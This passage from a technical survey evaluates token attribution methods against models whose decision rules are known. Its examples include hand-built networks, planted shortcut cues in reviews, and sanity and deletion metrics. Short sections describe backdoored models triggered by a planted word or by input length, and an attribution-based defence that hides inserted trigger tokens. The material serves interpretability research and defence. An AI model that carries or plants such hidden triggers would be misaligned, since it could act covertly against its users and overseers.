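None of the methods worked well on the automaton network. Saliency, gradient times input and LRP highlighted only the last letter when explaining the network's own answer, and integrated gradients gave erratic scores. Occlusion blanks a letter, which also resets the network's memory to its starting state, so a letter received a score only when the network would give a different answer for the text after it alone than for the whole string.

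Hao also removed the highest-scoring letter from each of 100 strings, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no relevant pair was left. The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better. The best possible result is 42.7% and random removal gives 96.1%.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
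| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |

Integrated gradients was nearly optimal on one network and nearly random on another, even though the two networks always give the same outputs. Users of a trained model don't know which kind of computation it has learned, so they can't tell which result applies to it.

Exact Shapley values of the true/false answer would not have this problem if removing a letter meant deleting it, because deletion always leaves a valid string, which both networks classify the same way. For aacb, each a would get 1/6, the c would get 0 and the b would get 2/3 in either network. Because the values would always be the same for both networks, they could never show whether a network uses counters or an automaton.

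### A network that counts pixels

Zhang and colleagues built a larger network by hand, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Each image contains patches of different colours on a plain background, and the network outputs the colour that covers the most pixels. Every pixel in a patch adds the same amount to its colour's score, so influence is spread evenly over the patches, as in the sum rule. Pixels of other colours count against the answer.

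The test compares each method's scores with the known pixels, and a method passes if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is at least 0.5. Zhang and colleagues treat the test as a sanity check, since a method that passes on this network could still fail on another.

Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey (20 out of 255 in each channel). DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. LIME, a surrogate method similar to ContextCite, passed or failed depending on how a separate program had divided the image into regions.

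The network also has a mode in which unfamiliar colours produce erratic outputs, as unfamiliar inputs can in a trained model. A common way to rank attribution methods is to insert pixels and measure how the output changes. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.02 with the true ranking in this mode, compared with 0.42 without the erratic outputs.

The dependence on a baseline should carry over to text, which has no natural equivalent of a plain background. Text can also be divided into words, sentences or paragraphs, much as an image is divided into regions. Other results may not carry over, because the network has no attention layers, and attention tends to average tokens instead of adding them.

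Transformers can also be built by hand. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns short programs into transformer weights. One of its example programs computes what fraction of the symbols so far are the letter x. Adding a threshold to that program would give a transformer version of the majority rule whose computation is fully known.

### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They inserted invented tokens into copies of real texts, set the label according to a rule, and mixed these copies with the original data. The rules were of three types:

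- One token: its presence determines the label.
- Token in context: a token determines the label only if a second token is also present.
- Ordered pair: two tokens are always present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They then checked that the models had learned the rule. BERT and an LSTM trained on the mixed data were right more than 99 percent of the time on new texts with planted cues, while models trained on the original data scored 50 percent. The table shows precision on long film reviews, which is how often the top-ranked token belonged to the cue or, for two-token cues, the share of the top two tokens that did.

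| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
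| LIME, 3,000 masks | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Most methods found a single token but did worse on pairs. Redundancy can't explain the misses, because the token-in-context rule is the all rule with two members and so requires both tokens. A precision of 0.50 typically means that a method found one token and missed the other. A reader ranking tokens by the length of the gradient would have had to check 26 tokens, on average, to find both in the LSTM trained on Wikipedia comments, but only two in BERT.

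Scoring tokens by the length of the plain gradient worked best on BERT, ahead of methods designed to correct the gradient's flaws. Averaging the gradient's entries instead lets positive and negative values cancel, as they did in Hao's counting network, and precision fell to about 0.4.

The baseline mattered here too. With BERT and the one-token cue, integrated gradients scored 0.79 on short reviews with a padding token as the baseline and 0.71 with a mask token. On long reviews, it scored 0.28 with padding and 0.99 with the mask. The better baseline on one dataset could therefore be the worse one on another. All of these figures come from a single training run per model.

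The ordered-pair test also shows that finding the important tokens doesn't explain how they matter. The same two tokens appear under both labels, and only their order differs. A perfect method would highlight both tokens in every text, but the highlighting wouldn't show that their order determines the label. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that salience scores don't reveal a model's logic or the interactions between its inputs.

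### A cue in every article

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) planted a widespread, innocuous cue in beer reviews. They labeled the reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Nothing else in the text predicted the label, so a model with high accuracy had to use the articles. Their LSTM with an attention layer was more than 97 percent accurate.

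Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention, or 10.3 percent on average over 11 training runs, so a reader looking at the attention weights would have had almost no reason to suspect the articles.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were randomly set to all "a" or all "the". When the matching articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 percent of the attention, and the irrelevant ones received about as much. The results also varied greatly between training runs, although every model exceeded 97 percent accuracy.

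Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which first select some of the words and then classify the text from those words alone. When all the articles carried the cue, these models selected the articles almost perfectly, except in one case at the lowest selection rate. In the harder version, they missed some relevant articles and included irrelevant ones. The good results depended on setting the models to select about 7 to 15 percent of the words, close to the true share of articles. Someone investigating an unknown cue would not know what percentage to set. A rationale model also can't explain an existing language model, because the selection step is part of the rationale model.

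This experiment shows that methods can overlook a cue spread over a whole text, but not how widely the influence was spread inside the network. As in the "any" rule, one article is enough to identify the label, so a network could rely on the first article and ignore the rest, in which case low attention to the others would be correct. Ablation, Shapley values and gradients remain untested on these reviews.

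### Length, style and syntax

A model trained to respond to input length can test whether a token attribution method detects a cue that is not a token. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) applied integrated gradients to two models, one that responded to a planted word and one that responded when its input exceeded a certain length. For the first model, the scores were concentrated on the planted word. For the second, no single word stood out, and the higher scores were spread over the text around and after the point where the input exceeded that length.

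If the model's response depended only on length, a baseline of zeros would give every token a score of zero. The scores were not all zero, which suggests that the response also depended on having real text in those positions. The highlighting was therefore informative about location. But it fell on ordinary words in a news story, and a reader who didn't already suspect length would probably look for an explanation in their meaning. Wen and colleagues present these examples as a qualitative comparison. They identified the cause through separate experiments that changed the position information but not the text.

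Attribution has also served as a defence against planted cues. In *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) hid the tokens with the highest LRP scores and reran the model. They designed the method for inserted words and fixed sentences, not for cues based on syntax or word substitution.

One of Li and colleagues' results may reflect dilution, with several words sharing the attribution so that fewer crossed the threshold for hiding. On offensive tweets, the defence lowered the cue's success rate by 61 percentage points when each tweet had one planted word, but by only 24 when each had three. However, the defence often worked on other datasets with three or five planted words, and Li and colleagues mainly blame unreliable scores for rare tokens in informal text.

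There is even less evidence on syntax. Bastings and colleagues left out syntactic cues because token scores suit words better, and they doubted that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. Leaving them out was a reasonable way to keep the test fair, but it makes high precision on planted words weak evidence of how well the methods detect grammatical cues.

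The nearest evidence on style comes from images. Zhou and colleagues added blur, brightness changes, colour shifts, noise or watermarks to randomly labelled photographs of birds. When the altered area covered 40 percent of the image, the best method, SHAP, placed an average of 69 percent of its scores inside it. The correct share would have been near 100 percent. Each method's performance depended strongly on the kind of alteration.

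### Parity and suppressor variables

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) generated 40,000 small images for each of several rules. In the XOR version, every image contains a T shape and an L shape, each either lighter or darker than the background. The label depends on whether the two shapes match in brightness. Neither shape alone predicts the label, so this is a parity rule with two members. Each shape covers about 256 pixels that carry the same information, so the images combine parity between the shapes with redundancy within each shape.

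Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods and found no overall winner. On XOR images with smoothed background noise, a simple edge-detection filter that doesn't use the model beat nearly all of them. The test design partly explains this result, because sharp shapes on a smooth background suit such a filter. But the result still shows that a plausible-looking map can score well without containing any information about the model.

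The smoothed noise makes the task harder because it creates suppressor variables. A suppressor is an input that has no statistical link to the label but helps the model cancel out noise elsewhere. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a small example with two signals, s_1 and s_2, and a disturbance d:

x_1 = s_1 + d, x_2 = s_2 − d, x_3 = d

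The label is the sign of s_1 s_2. A model can recover both signals from the inputs by computing

f = (x_1 − x_3)(x_2 + x_3)

The gradient of f is (s_2, s_1, s_1 − s_2). If s_1 is 2 and s_2 is −1, it is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor x_3 gets the largest score although it contains no information about the label. LIME and KernelSHAP, a surrogate method that estimates Shapley values, also assigned x_3 substantial importance.

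Clark and colleagues count such credit as a false positive because they define an important feature as one with a statistical link to the label. But the credit is correct as an account of what influenced the output, since changing x_3 changes f. A possible counterpart in text is the word "children's" in a review that calls a film frightening. The word doesn't indicate whether the film is good, but removing it could turn a complaint into praise. A high score on "children's" would be accurate but easy to misread as a sign that the model is biased against children's films.

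Gjølbye and colleagues propose a correction called PatternLocal, which starts with the weights w of a local linear surrogate and measures how each input varies with the surrogate's output across similar training examples. For x_3, this covariance is proportional to w_1 − w_2 + w_3, which is s_2 − s_1 + (s_1 − s_2) = 0, so the suppressor's score is zero. On the XOR images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods, but the researchers had tuned every method against the known answers, which nobody could do for a real model. PatternLocal also needs features that line up across training examples. Pixels in brain scans can meet this requirement, but tokens at the same position in different prompts have no fixed relation to each other.

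### A benchmark for widespread, innocuous cues

None of these experiments compares ablation, Shapley values, interaction indices and gradients on a transformer whose answer is known to depend on many innocuous tokens. Hao's counting network uses a suitable rule but has no attention. The beer reviews contain suitable cues, but a model can rely on a single word. The model hypnosis experiments used real transformers but did not compare attribution methods.

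A suitable benchmark could use a small transformer trained to base its answer on the share of tokens from an innocuous class. Each prompt would be an ordinary text with 101 slots, each filled by one of two interchangeable single-token words, such as "large" or "big". One word in each pair would belong to the class. The model would answer an unrelated question with "blue" if at least 51 slots held words from the class and with "green" otherwise. Removing a token would mean swapping it for its partner, which would keep the length and meaning of the text almost unchanged.

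The number of slots could be 11, 101 or 1,001. With 101 slots, the threshold could run from 1 (the any rule) through 51 (majority) to 101 (all). Redundancy, the number of first-list words beyond the threshold, would also vary. The correct scores are known for every combination. With 101 slots and a threshold of 51, each first-list word should get the following scores.

| First-list words present | Swap one word | Coefficient under random swaps | Shapley value |
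|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | about 10^−15 | 1/51 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.0009 | 1/75 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.08 | 1/101 |

All other tokens should get zero. The first row has no redundancy, so leave-one-out should succeed there and fail in the other two. Random swaps, which replace each first-list word with probability one half, should do best in the last row.

The training prompts would have to include many cases close to the threshold. If every text used only one list, the model could answer from a single slot, as in the beer reviews. A model that read only 11 random slots out of 101 would still be right about 75 percent of the time if 60 of the words came from the first list, but it would do little better than chance if 51 did.

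A model could be accurate without having learned to count, so the designers should also test random sets of first-list words of every size. The output should depend on how many words are present and hardly at all on which ones. The learned threshold will probably be gradual, but the correct Shapley values can still be calculated. If f(k) is the measured output with k first-list words, each word's correct Shapley value when m are present is [f(m) − f(0)]/m. A compiled transformer with the same rule would make even this measurement unnecessary.

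To separate finding influential words from explaining their influence, the benchmark needs a second model with the same thresholds and numbers of slots, but with complaints and compliments in place of "large" and "big". If both models follow their rules exactly, they have the same value function and therefore the same exact Shapley values. People would see the scores from one model and predict its answers to new texts, including paraphrases. If they predicted the complaints model well but the synonym model poorly, this would indicate that they were supplying the explanation themselves from the meaning of the highlighted words.

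## Which sanity checks would expose missed influence?

The best-known sanity checks test whether attribution scores depend on the model at all, and a method can pass them while missing every distributed effect. The usual deletion metrics don't help much either, because under the five rules they score every ranking of the tokens the same. Checks that remove or rewrite many tokens at once are more useful, and most need only a few hundred model runs.

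### Randomizing the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests and applied them to image classifiers. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the attribution map after each step. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so the map should change. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a second network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

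Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through the network, failed the parameter test because its maps stayed the same however many layers were random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. The signs of their scores changed almost at once, but the sizes still traced the outline of the object because both methods multiply by the image's pixels, which stay the same.

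In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) got a different result for text when they repeated the parameter test on a BERT model that classified film reviews. The similarity between the old and new integrated gradients scores fell to around zero. They suggest that multiplying by the input matters less for text because a token's score adds up many embedding entries, which have no visible outline and partly cancel. Their averages cover only ten inputs, but the result shows that a failure on images need not carry over to text.

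Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for an untrained network may too. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks without this problem, such as deciding whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On these tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation did change with the model and highlighted the right parts. They compared only two methods, mostly by inspecting example maps, but the reversal still shows that one failed test shouldn't rule out a method.

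Their objection may also apply to distributed influence. If a trained model uses all tokens equally, the correct map is flat. An untrained transformer that attends to every token about equally could also have a nearly flat map, so a correct method would seem to fail.

Passing is also weak evidence because it shows only that the scores depend on the weights or the training labels. Suppose a model's output is 0.5 if a particular word is present, plus 0.5 if at least 51 of the other 100 tokens are present. Leave-one-out gives the word 0.5 and every other token zero. With random weights, the word's score would no longer stand out, so leave-one-out would pass the parameter test despite missing half of the influence.

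### Deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most evaluations of attribution methods on text remove tokens and measure the change in output. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defines two such measures. Let r be the highest-scoring tokens in a text x, and m the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

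sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because removing the important tokens should lower the prediction's probability. Low sufficiency is also good because those tokens alone should nearly reproduce the prediction.

A deletion curve shows the output as tokens disappear one by one, starting with the highest score. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop:

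AOPC = (1/n) Σ_{i=1}^{n} [v(N) − v(N without the top i tokens)]

These measures work well when one token decides the output. For a prompt of 101 tokens, the AOPC is 1 if a method ranks the decisive token first and 0.01 if it ranks that token last, and random rankings average 0.5. Under the five rules, however, the output depends only on how many tokens remain, so every ranking gets the same results, shown below.

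| Rule | Comprehensiveness, top 10 tokens | Sufficiency, top 10 tokens | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Any | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Under majority, exact Shapley values correctly give every token 1/101, but they would get the same poor sufficiency score as random numbers that highlight ten arbitrary words.

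The results also depend on how a model combines its inputs. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, compared two toy models with four inputs each:

f_OR = 0.7(x_1 or x_2) + 0.3(x_3 or x_4)

f_AND = 0.7(x_1 and x_2) + 0.3(x_3 and x_4)

The best possible ranking for the first model has an AOPC of 0.60, lower than the 0.65 of the worst possible ranking for the second. Even without interactions, AOPC is lower when a model relies on more inputs. Correct scores have an AOPC of 0.75 for a sum with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, but 0.90 for one with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

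Edin and colleagues propose rescaling the AOPC so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. This makes models easier to compare, but under the five rules the best and worst rankings tie, so the formula divides zero by zero. If a real model came close to a tie, rescaling would stretch trivial differences between methods over the whole range. The best and worst scores before rescaling are therefore worth reporting too, since a narrow gap between them means that the order of the tokens hardly matters.

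### Comparisons with random tokens

An attribution method can look good on a raw deletion test because removing almost any text harms the output. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compared the 20 percent of tokens that the method ranked highest with 50 random sets of the same size. They kept each set, removed the other tokens, and counted how often the top tokens preserved more of the prediction than the random ones. In 18 of 56 English configurations, the top tokens did so less than half the time, so the attribution method did worse than chance.

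A low win rate is hard to interpret if influence is distributed. Under the five rules, the top tokens tie with every random set, and ties don't count as wins, so the win rate is zero. Basu and Chakraborty would call such scores "anti-faithful", although no ranking could do better. In a real model, small random differences would break the ties and bring the rate to about 50 percent, the same rate useless scores would get.

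How tokens are removed also matters. With a small Llama model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores had a win rate of 86.4 percent when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, but 42.6 percent when they replaced them with words from other texts.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that the metrics are also easy to inflate. They added a detector that recognized texts with missing words and changed the model's confidence only on those texts. On film reviews, this raised attention's score on the comprehensiveness metric from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing any prediction or explanation for a complete review. Even random highlighting reached 0.65.

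Before this manipulation, the film review models were 77.7 percent confident on average without the highlighted tenth of the text, and 85.8 percent confident with that tenth alone. Either part was nearly enough for a confident prediction, as one would expect if reviews repeat their verdict. The models may also be overconfident about fragments. Either way, low comprehensiveness is not clear evidence of a bad explanation.

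Deletion metrics are still common. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (December 2025) reports that its method won all 80 comparisons in deletion tests that removed whole sentences in order of their scores.

*Behind the [MASK]* (2026) likewise masks and restores the highest-scoring tokens to test explanations of a dementia detector. A dementia prediction could plausibly depend on speech habits spread over a whole text, in which case testing the top tokens would reveal little.

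*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) also uses deletion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a fourth measure to compare its new score with five older methods. To score a token, the method divides the probability of the response given the full prompt by its average probability when other plausible tokens replace that token, then takes the log. Only one token varies at a time, so the score would be zero under "any" and "majority". The evaluation covered seven short prompts, such as "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?", where a few words probably have most of the influence.

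Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, acknowledge that the order of a few top tokens dominates deletion results, which disadvantages methods that spread their scores. They examined a softer metric that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, but it had the opposite bias. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got a better result than integrated gradients, which kept only 18. They corrected this by making every method keep the same expected share of the text. Under majority, though, only the number of tokens kept matters, so equalizing it would leave almost nothing to separate the methods.

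### Counterfactual edits

Removing tokens also produces unnatural text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, avoided this by having a second language model, the editor, rewrite the important tokens:

1. Mask the 10 percent of tokens with the highest scores.
2. Give the editor the masked text and the label that the first model considers second most likely, and let it fill the gaps to fit that label.
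3. Check whether the first model's prediction changes.
4. If not, mask another 10 percent and repeat, up to 50 percent.

An attribution method does well if the prediction changes after few edits. The rewritten texts were much more natural than texts with mask tokens. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model, 1 to 11 percent of the rewritten texts were unusual by the researchers' measure, compared with 93 to 99 percent of the masked texts.

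Many methods barely beat random rankings. On short film reviews, the instruction-tuned model needed edits to 40 to 42 percent of the tokens when they were ranked by gradient norms, and about 45 percent when they were ranked randomly. On news articles, no method was consistently better than random. Distributed influence could explain these results, but so could bad scores or a weak editor.

The protocol misses the same kind of influence as deletion. If rewritten tokens count as absent, masking 50 of 101 tokens leaves a majority of 51 in place, so every method reaches the limit without changing the prediction. The edits also target a different label, so they mainly change what the text says and may leave cues such as formality or typos intact.

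### Removing everything that seems irrelevant

If a method scores 91 of 101 tokens near zero, the most direct check is to remove all 91 together. A large change in output shows that they matter jointly. Keeping only the other ten tokens lowers the output from 1 to 0 for the majority function and to 0.10 for the sum function.

The "any" rule also requires the reverse test. Its output stays at 1 when only ten tokens are kept, and also when those ten are removed and the other 91 are kept. The first result alone could suggest that the 91 are irrelevant, but together the results show that the influence is redundant, so neither group should be called irrelevant.

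Removing all the low-scoring tokens together can still miss their influence if their effects cancel. In the earlier example of 100 typos with canceling effects, removing all of them changes nothing, but removing a random 50 would typically shift the log-odds by about 0.5. It is therefore worth also testing random halves of the low-scoring tokens.

The calculation is the same as for sufficiency, and Basu and Chakraborty set a precedent for comparing the result with random sets of equal size. Using it to test the zero scores rather than to grade the top tokens is an inference from the five rules.

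### Removing random fractions

A second check, which doesn't use the attribution scores, is to remove random sets of tokens of different sizes, run the model several times for each size, and plot the output against the number of tokens removed. Testing 20 sets at each of 20 sizes takes 400 runs. Each of the five rules gives a different curve.

| Rule | 1 removed | 2 removed | 50 removed | 51 removed | 100 removed | Shape |
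|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | Straight line |
| Any | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change until the last token |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Step near one half |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Immediate drop |
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Alternation |

Removing tokens in multiples of 10 always leaves an odd number, so the parity rule would give the same results as the "any" rule. Stopping at 50 percent, as the *ERASER* bins do, can hide the sudden change in output under the majority rule.

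A plot should show every run, not only the average curve. If a single token decides the output, a random half of the prompt contains it about half the time, so the average falls in a straight line, just as it does under sum. But with half the tokens removed, the individual results are all about 0.5 under sum, and a mixture of zeros and ones when one token decides.

It should also use both probability and log-odds, since effects that simply add up in log-odds can look like a step in probability.

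Published evaluations contain parts of this check. Huang and Chan varied the share of text kept from 5 to 95 percent and used random scores as a baseline for attribution methods. *ERASER* also reports random rankings as a baseline. Reading the curve's shape as evidence of how tokens combine is an inference from the toy rules, and real prompts will often produce mixtures of these shapes.

### Changing style and meaning separately

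The removal tests can locate influence but can't show whether it is literal. To check this, an investigator can write four versions of a prompt, such as a formal complaint, a casual complaint, formal praise and casual praise. The influence is mainly literal if the output changes with the message (complaint or praise), and mainly non-literal if it changes with the style. The effect of style may also depend on the message, and detecting that requires comparing all four versions.

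One paraphrase is not enough, because it changes length, rare words and sentence structure along with formality. Several paraphrases by different writers would make the comparison more reliable, and readers should confirm that each one keeps the original meaning.

The experiments on model hypnosis and on harmful examples in prompts are precedents for parts of this check, since they varied wording or framing while keeping the content nearly or exactly the same. Basu and Chakraborty similarly translated English film reviews into French and German to separate the effect of language from differences between datasets. The win rate for GPT-2 in German fell from 52.4 percent on native texts to 34.1 percent on translations. They were evaluating attribution scores, not looking for the cause of an output. The full four-way comparison for diagnosing token attribution is a proposal based on the earlier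 distinction between finding influence and explaining it.

### Neutral text of the same length

Comparing the effect of deleting text with the effect of replacing it with neutral text of the same token count can show whether prompt length is the cause, as in the earlier example. If both edits change the output, the words or their style probably matter, and the four versions above can help tell which.

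Basu and Chakraborty used a similar check, filling gaps with words from other texts and excluding words that indicated a label. On long film reviews, the small Llama model's win rate was 91.8 percent with this replacement and 71.3 percent with deletion, probably because deletion left so little of the review. But they inserted individual words, which produced phrases such as "gorgeous a seductive an". A neutral passage should be fluent, because broken grammar would be a new cue. Even a fluent passage will have its own style, so the check needs several passages from different sources.

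### Repeating with new random seeds

Methods that sample masks or token orders should be run at least twice with different seeds. Under the majority function, two runs of 100 orders each would share only about one of their top ten tokens, but this doesn't mean the scores themselves are pure noise. If all the true scores are equal, the differences between estimates are only noise, no matter how many orders are sampled.

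A better test is to choose the low-scoring tokens in one run and add up their scores in another, because the total can be clear even when the individual scores are unstable. In the majority example, the top ten tokens from the first run would account for only about 10 percent of the effect in the second, and the other 91 for about 90 percent, with a standard error of 3 points.

Averaging over many texts can help in the same way. *Behind the [MASK]* averages each word's scores over all its occurrences, both with and without their signs. A small effect that recurs in hundreds of texts could stand out from the noise even if it is invisible in any one text.

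Stable scores can still be wrong. Leave-one-out gives zero under majority every time, so repeating it would not reveal the mistake. Hardware variation can also hide very small effects. Shilpika and colleagues note that log-probabilities can vary between identical runs on graphics processors, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. They used settings that make the results repeatable. Without such settings, an investigator should first run the unchanged prompt several times, since a token's effect means little if it is smaller than the variation between those runs.

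## Does it help to attribute to groups or internal features instead of tokens?

The score for 087 can be accurate without explaining why that number pushes the model towards owls. One response is to score something other than tokens. Scoring larger pieces of text, such as sentences, mainly helps to locate influence. To explain it, the scored unit must be meaningful in itself, such as a property of the writing or a concept that the network represents internally.

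### From sentences down to words

MExGen, a method from Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, starts with large units and splits only those that seem important:

1. Remove sentences and give each sentence s a score ξ_s for the effect on the output.
2. Rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1: ψ_s = 2(ξ_s − min ξ)/(max ξ − min ξ) − 1.
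3. Split a sentence into phrases or words only if its rescaled score reaches a set threshold and is among the k highest.
4. Score the new mixture of sentences and smaller pieces.

The scores can come from leave-one-out, a surrogate similar to ContextCite's, or a local version of Shapley values. In a test that removed the highest-ranked fifth of the text, all three did better than an existing Shapley tool in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Leave-one-out was always within 3 points of the best version. This suggests that few of these summaries and answers depended on redundant text, although the test could easily miss redundancy because it removed only the top fifth.

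A sentence score can recover distributed influence if the effects add up, since twenty typos that each add 0.1 to the log-odds together add 2. It also works if one sentence contains every copy of a fact. Otherwise, the result depends on where the boundaries fall. Suppose we divide the 101 toy tokens into halves of 51 and 50, then divide the larger half into 26 and 25. The table gives the size of the change in output when we remove one piece and keep the rest.

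| Rule | Half of 51 | Half of 50 | Piece of 26 | Piece of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the majority rule, removing the larger half leaves 50 tokens, one short of a majority, so that half gets all the credit even though its tokens are no different from the others. After the next split, removing either piece leaves at least 75 tokens, so the effect that justified the split disappears. Under the "any" rule, the search finds no effect even at the first step, because either half alone is enough to produce the output.

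The rescaling step also fails if every sentence has the same score, because the formula then divides zero by zero. If the scores differ slightly because of noise, the formula stretches those differences over the whole range, and MExGen splits whichever sentence happened to score highest.

Shapley values for groups also depend on the boundaries. With groups of 51 and 50 tokens under a majority rule, the larger group reaches the threshold alone and the smaller one never changes the output, so they score 1 and 0. With groups of 34, 34 and 33, any two are enough, so each scores 1/3. Summing token scores would give the first two groups 0.505 and 0.495, which is a fairer description but takes many more runs. MExGen's surrogate and its Shapley version also limit how many units they remove together, but in a prompt of ten sentences with about ten tokens each, the majority output changes only after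 five or six sentences are removed.

A group can include words that aren't next to each other. In the beer reviews of Zhou and colleagues, where only "a" or "the" predicted the label, swapping all the articles together would have revealed the cue immediately. But anyone who groups the articles has already guessed that they matter.

Attribution to groups also depends on how a change in the output is measured. When a model returns only text, MExGen uses a similarity measure to compare the answer to the altered input with the original answer, and such measures mostly track meaning. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 64 percent preferred explanations based on one of these measures, while 31 percent preferred those based on the model's probabilities. If people find scores that track meaning more convincing, a survey is a poor way to choose a method for detecting non-literal influence.

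### Properties as units

An investigator can also score a property of the text, such as its tone. This means taking several texts, writing each one with and without the property while keeping the content fixed, and averaging the difference in output:

effect of property = average over texts of [output with property − output without property]

Rewriting changes every token that carries the property, so redundancy and synergy no longer hide the effect. If all 101 tokens in the toy example lose the property together, the output falls from 1 to 0 under each of the five rules. Rewriting would still miss the effect of parity over 100 tokens, as Shapley values do.

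The number of runs needed depends on the number of properties, not on the length of the prompt. Tone, spelling and length, with two versions each, give eight combinations, and ten rewrites of each combination take 80 runs. The same runs show whether the properties interact, for example whether typos matter only in formal text. The result is also easier to use than a heatmap, whose 101 word scores apply to only one prompt. "Formal wording makes refusal more likely" is a prediction about other prompts that anyone can test.

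Boonbandansook and colleagues ran a test of this kind by translating the numbers. This helped separate the concept of a number from its token, but it didn't show how the number is connected to the animal.

The main weakness is that someone must think of the property first. Nobody would list "mentions 087" among the likely reasons for a preference for owls, and Zur and colleagues found the pair by searching the model's output probabilities. Checking the spread among rewrites partly guards against this problem. If ten rewrites have the same tone, spelling and length, but their log-odds differ far more than repeated runs of one prompt do, then something missing from the list is influencing the output. That is a reason to keep looking, although the spread can't identify the missing property.

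### Attribution graphs

Another option is to attribute to the network's internal states. In an attribution graph, these states are the nodes, and each edge estimates how much one state contributed to a later one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested whether such graphs help to diagnose ordinary benchmark failures in small Qwen3 models. They located the first wrong token in an answer, found an alternative that would have led to a correct answer, and used a version of LRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits. They then judged by hand whether a heatmap over the input showed the cause of the failure and, if it didn't, whether a graph did.

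The heatmap alone revealed the cause of most failures on instruction following, coding and agentic tasks. In mathematics, a substantial fraction of failures had no visible cause in either the heatmap or the graph. In one of these, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175 to the power of 20 after "1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1. In a more detailed analysis of 57 failures from all the benchmarks except the agentic one, the heatmap revealed the cause in 34 (60 percent) and gave no clue in the other 23, some of which the graph then explained. The paper's rates for the same benchmarks imply about 145 usable failures, so the 60 percent is only a rough guide.

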